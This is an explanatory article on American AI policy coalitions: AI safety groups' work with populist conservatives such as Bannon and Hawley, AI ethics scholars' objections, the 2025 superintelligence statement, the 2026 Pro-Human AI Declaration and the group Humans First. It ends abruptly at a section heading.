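# AI safety advocates' work with populist conservatives and the objections of AI ethics scholars

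## The two camps in AI criticism and the split on the American right

Since 2025, American organisations that campaign against catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence have worked with the part of the right that distrusts large technology companies. They have cooperated with Republican senators such as Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, and have gathered signatures from broadcasters such as Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Supporters say that no American AI law can pass or last without conservative votes. Critics from the field of AI ethics say that this work makes an authoritarian movement more respectable and abandons civil rights. Two older disputes contribute to this disagreement: one among critics of AI, who differed well before 2025 over which harms matter most, and one within Donald Trump's coalition over how much freedom to give the technology industry.

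### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety is the research and advocacy community chiefly concerned with catastrophic or extinction-level harm from advanced AI. Its central worry is loss of control. Developers may build systems more capable than people before they know how to give those systems goals compatible with human interests, and may then be unable to correct them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signers, including the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

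Much of the AI safety community grew out of online forums around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and out of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses calculation to try to do the most good. The movement's main grant-maker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $530 million into work on AI risk since 2016, according to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*. People in AI safety mostly want rules for the most powerful systems: tests before release, outside audits, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for developers and, in the stricter versions, a halt to development. Their concerns have grown since 2023 and, Justen notes, now include job loss, child safety and the concentration of power in a few companies, all of which also trouble many conservatives.

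AI ethics is the research and advocacy community chiefly concerned with present harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploitation and concentrated corporate power. It took shape in the mid-2010s, when researchers found racial bias in facial recognition and in software that courts used in sentencing. Its most prominent figure is Timnit Gebru, who studied bias in AI at Google until she and the company parted in a public dispute in 2020. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, is one of its main organisations. People in AI ethics usually call for openness about data and models, assessments of how systems affect the people they judge, protection for workers, and accountability for companies. Some of its scholars want more than that, including slowing the industry, a goal also found in AI safety. In a conversation in Communications of the ACM, the sociologist Alex Hanna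 argued for going beyond the impact assessments in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed federal law, and Gebru objected that reactive laws of this kind "don't slow anyone down".

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects the many complaints that AI ethics scholars and AI safety advocates make about each other, but warns that the picture of two opposed teams is a caricature. Ethics scholars regard extinction scenarios as speculation and the numbers attached to them as guesswork. They see safety advocates as a narrow circle, mostly white, male, affluent and highly educated, whose fears draw money and regulators' attention away from people whom AI already harms. Some trace the whole AI safety programme to a set of ideologies with roots in eugenics, which Gebru and Émile Torres call TESCREAL. Safety advocates complain that critics ridicule their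 arguments instead of answering them. They also say that repairing bias in today's models is futile if nobody can control the systems now being built.

Bristow and colleagues trace much of this to one factual disagreement, over how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at five per cent will rank it above almost every other problem, while someone who puts it near zero will think funds and attention are going to a fantasy and may question the motives of those who promote it. The two communities also have different values. Safety researchers lean towards the greatest good of the greatest number, including future generations, while AI ethics scholars give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Yet both support many of the same policies, and neither believes that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously.

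### The pause letter of 2023

An exchange in March 2023 brought the quarrel to wide public attention. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found (Fortune, 2023), published an open letter dated 22 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, subject to outside audit. The letter also called for new regulators, oversight of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. It eventually drew 31,810 signatures. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open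 Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that it sought no ban on AI research in general or on products already on sale.

The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of ever-larger language models by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four rejected the letter within days. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these recommendations, in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In another passage, reproduced by Axbom (2023), they tied the institute to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.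 They linked that outlook to a vision of enhanced posthumans who colonise space.

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) posted the reply. Gebru founded DAIR, with support from the MacArthur Foundation, so that researchers could study AI independently of the large companies. According to the summary above DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms are already present and result from what people and corporations do with automated systems, and regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell criticised the letter for the interests it served, saying in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring current harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters also reported that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which published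 the letter.

Both sides wanted oversight of the companies and ways to tell real media from synthetic, but they disagreed about the danger. The signatories saw the machine itself as the threat and asked whether humanity should build "nonhuman minds" that might replace it. Gebru and her co-authors saw the threat as a company with too much power and too little accountability, and thought talk of digital minds helped to hide it. One part of their reply now looks weaker. They treated "human-competitive intelligence" as imaginary, but by 2026 even *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, a sceptical survey in The American Conservative, remarked that few people still doubted how sophisticated the technology was. Their point about responsibility does not depend on how capable the systems are, and it affects the choice of allies, because people who fear unequal power will first ask what a prospective ally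 does with power, whereas people who fear the machine can work with anyone willing to stop it.

Some on both sides tried to reconcile the two camps. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation now called Encode, jointly proposed policies against present harms as well as emerging threats. But the resentment lasted. In the letter described in Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, Gebru and others complained that technology executives had long defined the dangers of AI in the press, while the harms fell on communities like their own.

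### What civil-rights commitments means

The phrase covers rules against algorithmic discrimination, the legal doctrine of disparate impact, and limits on surveillance. A hiring example shows how the first two fit together. Suppose a company trains software to screen applications, using records of the people it hired over the past ten years, most of them men. The software is not given applicants' sex, but it learns to mark down gaps in employment, which are more common among mothers. Although nobody in the company meant to turn women away, the software passes 200 of the 500 men who apply, or 40 per cent, and 100 of the 500 women, or 20 per cent.

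Disparate impact is the legal doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, without proof of intent. The US Supreme Court adopted it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about diploma and test requirements that kept Black workers out of better jobs. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies have long treated a gap as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. In the example the ratio is one half. The employer can still defend the software by showing that it measures something the job requires, and the applicants can respond that a less unequal method would have worked as well. The doctrine matters more for software than for human managers because a statistical model has no intentions. Without the doctrine, the women in the example would have to prove that somebody at the company intended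 this result.

This is also why the word "safety" causes offence. Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving it for extinction implies that people suffer no safety problem when a biased system denies them a job, a loan or a fair hearing.

The left has partners on the right in seeking limits on surveillance, such as restrictions on police use of face recognition and on the sale of personal data to government agencies. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* reports that Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has looked for common ground with libertarian Republicans, and that Republicans in Pennsylvania and West Virginia have joined Democrats on bills against the misuse of personal data.

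### The tech right and the populist conservatives

Trump's second administration depends on two groups with opposed views of AI. One of them, the tech right, consists of investors, founders and officials who want fast AI development with little regulation. Its members include David Sacks, an investor and co-host of the "All-In" podcast, and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks spent the first year of the term as Trump's "AI czar", the adviser in charge of AI policy. The tech right argues that the United States is in a race with China, that slowing AI would delay cures and economic growth, and that heavy rules would protect the largest companies from smaller rivals. It therefore favours preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject.

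Senator Ted Cruz of Texas is usually considered the tech right's ally in Congress because he championed the 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The American Conservative instead places him in a middle camp of business-minded Republicans and credits him with really trying to balance competing interests. It says this camp includes the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans, most of whom know little about AI, hold weak views on it and side with the tech right by default.

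Populist conservatives are the nationalist, often religious wing of the American right that distrusts large technology companies. This wing includes Hawley, Trump's former chief strategist Bannon, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, who entered Congress from Georgia in 2021. Its members worry about jobs, children, religious and family life, and rule by a small technological elite, which Bannon calls "technofeudalism". Some governors share part of this outlook. The Daily Herald lists Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas with Hawley among the Republicans who think unchecked AI growth could make the party lose its populist appeal.

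The groups clashed over state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argue in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, published on Schneier on Security, that the order served economic elites at the expense of the consumer protections that populists want.

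The tech right has kept the upper hand in the White House. Sacks gave up his post in 2026, but *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes him as a powerful outside adviser who co-chairs the president's science council, where Andreessen also sits. In May 2026, officials alarmed by the abilities of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, considered government review before release. Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected to a 90-day review. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy". *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over as AI czar in October with a task force on risks and opportunities. He told reporters that the president wanted America to stay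 ahead in superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Not all Republicans in Congress followed. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen told the broadcaster MS NOW they took the risks seriously.

This gave AI safety groups an opening. They had no standing in the White House, and Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Populist conservatives already distrusted the same companies, and they could speak to the undecided middle of the party in its own language. Basu writes that staff at AI laboratories feared warnings of catastrophe would come to look like anti-Trump politics. That charge is harder to make when the warning comes from Bannon or Hawley. The two groups had already converged on some demands, including the familiar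 AI safety proposal that powerful models should need government approval before release. Straight Arrow News' *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* reports that Humans First, an organisation led by the veteran Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, asked Trump to require such approval.

It is less certain how much such partners can achieve. Bannon conceded in The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* that the accelerationists were, on paper, by far the strongest coalition. A source told Axios that nobody in Humans First had any influence in the White House. Some conservative outlets have disowned the group as astroturf, a campaign that only poses as a citizens' movement.

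### The camps in late 2026

Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, an organisation that trains progressive campaigners to use AI, has written the fullest account of these groups. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists six: the tech right, AI safety, AI ethics, pragmatists who shape the text of bills, "MAGA populists" on the right and "AI populists" on the left. The left-wing populists care more about who controls AI than about what it will become. An earlier edition, *AI Factions*, noted that "safety" means extinction risk to one faction, discrimination to another and child protection to conservatives, while the tech right sees it as an excuse for rules that favour big firms. It also concluded that AI safety, AI ethics and the left-wing populists all lacked power in the White House.

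Justen's guide, which covers events up to December 2025, reaches the same conclusion about the first two. He works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and discloses that Coefficient Giving funds the center. That connection is relevant to his claim that AI ethics has dissolved into a left-leaning coalition "largely opposed to AI", which many scholars in the field would dispute.

The camps differ as much in their political spending as in their beliefs. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna supplied most of its funds. Its main opponent is Public First, led by former representatives Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Anthropic gave Public First $40 million. By Gage's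 count, tech-right committees spent $27.9 million in the 2026 midterm campaign, while AI safety and left-wing populist committees together spent $44.4 million. AI ethics groups and the populist right spent nothing on candidates.

Democrats won widely that November, and most of the Republicans backed by Public First lost. Some technology leaders began planning to change strategy, according to a Washington Post report in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026).

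The labels do not fit every organisation. Gage lists the Alliance for a Better Future, which spent money on Republican Senate candidates, as a pro-AI ally of the tech right. The American Conservative calls it a socially conservative policy group and quotes its adviser Brad Littlejohn comparing unconstrained AI development to a runaway train.

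## The superintelligence statement of 2025 and the Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a much shorter appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. Unlike the pause letter, the Statement sets no fixed term and names no regulators or audits, which helps explain how both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, could sign it.

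The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction. It says the statement aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does, so the signatures were meant to show people with doubts that others shared them.

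The institute was less careful about what it wanted to prohibit. The preamble speaks of AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), has "most" cognitive tasks, a lower bar that a system could clear while people still did better at many kinds of work. (The institute's website now dates this release 27 March 2026, but it belongs to the October launch.)

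### Who signed the Statement

More than 15,000 people signed on the first day, and almost 65,000 had signed by the end of the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Growth then slowed, and the total reached 71,390 in July 2026, more than twice the pause letter's total. Of those names, 5,000 came from a petition by Ekō, an international campaigning organisation.

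The signers included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Seven former members of Congress from both parties and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. In *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Center for AI Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to back an open letter on the subject.

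Bannon's and Glenn Beck's support gave the statement much of its news value. In the Reuters report *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, Dastin named them before Hinton and Bengio and took Bannon's support as a sign of possible unease on the populist right. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* highlighted Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. A week earlier, David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" about AI.

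How the institute approached Bannon and Beck is unclear, and neither man immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. The most likely link to Bannon is Joe Allen, who covered technology for Bannon's programme, *War Room*. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller spoke about AI risk at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, he mentions an interview with Allen and says Allen had recently interviewed Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about extinction. Bannon's audience was therefore hearing the AI safety case before the Statement appeared, and Max Tegmark later invited Allen to the meetings behind the Declaration. This makes Allen a plausible go-between but does not prove that he secured Bannon's signature. There is no comparable evidence for Beck.

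The approach to religious leaders was more public. Tegmark appeared on a National Association of Evangelicals podcast with the association's president, Walter Kim, and discussed the need for faith communities to raise AI as a moral issue. Kim signed both the Statement and the Declaration.

### The poll released with the Statement

The institute wanted to show that the public agreed with the signers. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Few respondents could have had a settled view of superintelligence, so the pollsters described it first. They defined "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. They said that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, and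 that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description ended with the enormous benefits that proponents expect and the extreme risks that critics fear.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of respondents said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, and 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73 per cent support, with 12 per cent against, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe.

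The institute overstated some of these results. It reported in its release that 64 per cent wanted to wait for scientific agreement on safety, but nearly half of that group rejected superhuman AI outright, and the rest chose an answer about confirmed safety rather than scientific consensus. Tegmark went further and said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure appears to include everyone except the 5 per cent who chose the fastest option. It therefore includes people with no firm opinion and roughly 11 per cent who would leave development to normal business processes.

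Respondents could also support several approaches, and some must have backed contradictory ones. Heavy regulation was the most popular approach among those who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can already do, but 39 per cent of them supported unrestricted development. Agreement with a pollster's proposal also doesn't show that people care much about it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI, below jobs and human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

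Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among both Republicans and Democrats. The 16 per cent who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI under current conditions leaned Republican, but they were also unusually young and male. Bannon's signature was therefore closer to ordinary Republican opinion than White House policy was.

### What a signature on the Statement means

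The Statement commits signers to an aim and two conditions, but not to any means of achieving the aim. It mentions no bill, agency or treaty, and does not explain who would judge whether scientists had reached consensus or the public had been won over. Even people close to the campaign described it in different ways. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, while the institute's newsletter announced that 65,000 people had signed to ban superintelligence.

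One supporter, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), read the statement narrowly in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He took it to mean that nobody should be allowed to go ahead with a project that has a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence under anything like present conditions, but that ordinary AI development may continue. On this reading, critics who believe superintelligence is many years away should expect the prohibition to have almost no downside in the meantime.

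Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thought the statement's vagueness hid the real choice. Preventing every company and government from building superintelligence would take some form of global coordination, and Ball feared this would create a world body with essentially unchecked power. He also objected to requiring developers to prove safety first, because he could not see how existing research would proceed under that condition. He wrote that he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence.

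Tegmark answered that campaigners rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander also defended broad declarations as a first step, which lets people know that they agree before they work out plans. Ball replied that child-labour laws are far easier to implement. The difference is real, because one country can end child labour within its borders whatever its neighbours do, whereas a single uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere would defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence. The aim may still be reasonable despite Ball's objection, but two people can sign in good faith and then disagree about nearly everything a government would have to do.

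### The New Orleans meeting

The institute wanted a coalition to help write its next text, which was longer. About 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in January 2026, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) in The Verge. Nguyen places the meeting in early January, but the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) dates it to 26 to 28 January. Guests did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat what they hear but not to reveal who said it.

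The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests came to dominate other events through their size and funding. The decision broke with the institute's past, as Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had endorsed the AI principles it drew up at Asilomar, California, in 2017. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that former colleagues now ran corporations racing for general AI, and that the US government, the one body able to restrain them, was backing them instead.

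Tegmark invited Allen to New Orleans, and before that to a smaller trial meeting in Manhattan. By the time Nguyen wrote, Allen had left *War Room* and was a senior fellow at Humans First. Other participants came from both camps of AI criticism and from the established right, including Soares, staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, and two people from the Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank behind Project 2025. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, argued in his biography on the meeting's page that the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety harmed both sides.

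According to Richardson's *Keep the Future Human*, written for the G20 Interfaith Forum, Aguirre opened by describing a "race to replace" human workers and companions. He told the audience that 95 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted AI regulation, far more than the 73 per cent who supported heavy regulation in the institute's own poll. Participants then discussed whether AI would concentrate wealth and power, whether it would erode human dignity, and how it would affect freedom and privacy. The privacy discussion touched on algorithmic decisions about jobs and loans.

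Allen was surprised by how quickly people agreed. They opposed weapons that kill without human control, chatbots that exploit children's emotional attachment, and legal personhood for AI. Even the least popular principle was approved by 94 per cent of those present. But the institute had chosen the guests, and NBC News' *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* (2026) describes New Orleans as a ratification meeting that followed several smaller drafting sessions. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the text but did not attend. The high approval shows that left and right could find common principles, but not how a less carefully chosen group would have voted.

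### The Declaration and its signers

The institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March 2026. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34 principles under five themes:

- **Keeping humans in charge:** off-switches for powerful systems, independent review before development of highly autonomous ones, and no systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown.
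- **Avoiding concentration of power:** no AI monopolies, no government bailouts, and democratic support for major changes to work and society.
- **Protecting the human experience:** safety tests for chatbots before release, labels on AI-generated content, and no exploitation of children's emotions.
- **Human agency and liberty:** no legal personhood for AI, rights over personal data, and protection for free speech and religious practice.
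- **Responsibility and accountability for AI companies:** legal liability for developers, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

The Declaration's first theme includes the Statement's demand almost word for word. AI safety groups thereby gained the support of teachers' and actors' unions for a prohibition on superintelligence. In return, they endorsed aims that had never been central to their work, such as shared prosperity and the defence of family bonds. The Declaration, which Bannon signed, does not mention discrimination in any of its principles, although one requires AI to be free from "authoritarian interests".

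More than 40 organisations backed the Declaration at its release. They included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and the Progressive Democrats of America from labour and the left, and the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders from the right. The AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, did not sign. The Declaration's organisers had wrongly listed it instead of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body, and The Verge printed a correction. Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio and Russell, who had all signed the 2025 statement, also signed the Declaration, as did the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

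The list on the Declaration's website, which also hosts the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), has since grown to more than 200 organisations. Its length is a poor measure of its significance, because it includes a travel website, a sports photography business and several duplicates. The absences are more informative. The ACLU, EPIC and the Heritage Foundation all had people in New Orleans but are not on the list, and neither are DAIR or the AI Now Institute. Some signatories do come from AI ethics. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and now leads the Signal Foundation, signed as an individual, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy signed as an organisation.

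Signers agree with "the spirit" of the principles, but not necessarily with each one. The Project Liberty Institute added a note that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy. Allen told NBC News that the signers ranged from "reasonable techno-optimists" to "quasi-Luddites". Not all of them shared the fear of extinction, as The Philadelphia Inquirer observed of the AI safety movement's new allies. Such a loose agreement might still be useful. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union alone could put only so much pressure on lawmakers, but that lawmakers would become nervous if other unions, churches and some of its political opponents joined it.

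The institute supported the launch with another poll and an $8 million advertising campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The poll asked 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February to choose between two visions of AI. Eighty per cent, including 73 per cent of Trump voters and 89 per cent of Harris voters, preferred human control, child protection, privacy rights and corporate accountability, while 10 per cent preferred fast progress with few rules. Voters who cared about any one item in the first vision had a reason to choose it, so the result is weak evidence of support for the whole package. The question on superintelligence is more informative because it was asked on its own. Sixty-nine per cent favoured prohibiting it on the Statement's conditions and 9 per cent disagreed.

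### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

On 15 September 2026 the institute brought parts of the coalition together in public at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed the announced speakers, who included Marsha Blackburn, Greg Casar, Weingarten, Kim, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The actor Ashley Judd spoke about bias against women in AI.

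The weekend before the event, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to rein in development of the most advanced systems so that researchers could study the dangers. Altman and Musk endorsed his essay. On the Monday, Trump made his "hoax" remarks and rejected new federal rules.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont spoke first and Bannon directly after him. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, report that Bannon praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk" and that both men attacked the power of a few technology billionaires. Sanders wanted Congress to legislate, and said he would introduce a bill with Casar the following week to ban the development of superintelligence. But Bannon wanted Trump to use his executive powers, because he thought legislation on such a complicated technology would take too long. He had already sought executive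 action in May, when he and more than 60 other Trump allies signed the Humans First letter on approval of new models, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

They were even further apart on China. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. This was the problem Ball had raised about the Statement a year earlier. A treaty would require Beijing's cooperation, while a technology blockade treats Beijing as an adversary. Neither text Bannon had signed obliged him to support Sanders' treaty or bill.

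Neither route looked open that week. The day before, Trump had ruled out the action Bannon wanted. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that Congress might need to set some guardrails but could not accept a moratorium on AI development. The House was also about to leave Washington until after the November elections.

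## Conservative advocacy groups, their founders and their money

AI safety organisations collected signatures from conservatives and also helped to create and fund groups that address conservatives directly. The best documented of these groups is Humans First, which began in early 2026 as a project of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit that published the 2023 extinction statement. By the end of April, Humans First was a pro-Trump organisation led by a Tea Party veteran.

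### The founding of Humans First

In May 2025 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hired the journalist John Sherman to make AI risk a "kitchen-table conversation for people across the country", according to its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. Joe Allen, who then covered technology for Steve Bannon's *War Room*, already summed up his own beliefs as "Humans First". Allen, a former concert rigger, objects above all to transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond the human condition. He thinks it should alarm Christians in particular, because it places human invention above God's creation. He never expected AI to bring collective ruin, but he thought warnings of it, even exaggerated ones, could be the basis of a social movement.

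Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account of what followed. In 2025 Allen met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, the managing director and executive director of CAIS, and he says they began discussing a new group that summer. Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated it in California in January 2026. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, also names Zhang and Agarwal and adds that they incorporated a companion lobbying body two months later.

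Humans First acknowledged the connection when reporters asked. Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser, confirmed in NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* that CAIS had incubated the group and given it a start-up loan, which it would repay after raising donations from individuals. An organiser also told the independent newsletter Spitfire News about the incubation.

The plan was a nonpartisan movement with separate left and right coalitions. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, ran the left coalition. Members of CAIS asked others in AI safety to suggest a leader for the right one. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended Amy Kremer. Kremer had met Allen the previous December.

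Kremer organised some of the earliest Tea Party protests in 2009 and later founded Women for Trump. She was a leading denier of the 2020 election result and helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Steinhauser told Transformer that he valued her ability to handle the media and inspire people to act.

The group held nine town halls in the first weeks of March 2026. Spitfire News reports that the tour began in four Florida cities, where Kremer and Alice Rothbauer, a county Republican official who had become the group's Florida director, campaigned for Ron DeSantis's AI bill. Allen promoted the tour on *War Room*.

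All three organisers who spoke at the New York meeting, in a church on the Upper West Side, came from the left, and some of the audience wore merchandise for the city's socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Allen sat in a back corner without speaking. The organisers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir, and from their largest investors. People in the audience worried about entry-level jobs, electricity prices and surveillance. The organisers also raised the possibility of AI surpassing human intelligence and killing everyone, but McCoy thought everyday worries should come first. "These are the things that people are feeling right now," he said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, adding that this did not mean people disbelieved in Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

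### The break with the left

During the New York meeting, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, shared Schachtel's article on X. NBC News counted more than 21 million views of the post, and Elon Musk called the article "troubling". A month after the meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", with Kremer as its chair.

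In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said the joint organisation was a great idea that "just wasn't going to work" because left and right use different language and work in different ways. Transformer found that criticism from accelerationists, people who want AI development to go faster, also seemed to have played a significant part. Several of those critics had influence with Trump, who tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats. The two explanations are compatible, since a leader who needs the trust of Trump's supporters has good reason to avoid formal ties with people who campaigned for Harris.

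The change led some of the group's founders to leave. Allen, who wanted to belong to neither political side, left. McCoy helped turn the left coalition into a separate organisation but departed before that work was complete. Kremer hired people from Trump's campaigns and first administration. Her Texas director, Cathy Latham, had signed a false certificate that Trump won Georgia in 2020. Georgia prosecutors indicted Latham over it in 2023, and Trump later pardoned her, according to The New Republic's *It's a Good Thing*.

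Kremer also moved the group towards a cause with a larger following, local opposition to data centres. She compared this opposition to the Tea Party in Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026), which reported plans for rallies on 18 July in at least 13 places across five states. In October the group published an "America First AI Policy" platform, which included export controls and visa restrictions, according to Gold's *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (2026). Many people in AI safety also favour controls on exports of advanced chips, but visa restrictions come from the nationalist right.

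### Other conservative groups and their donors

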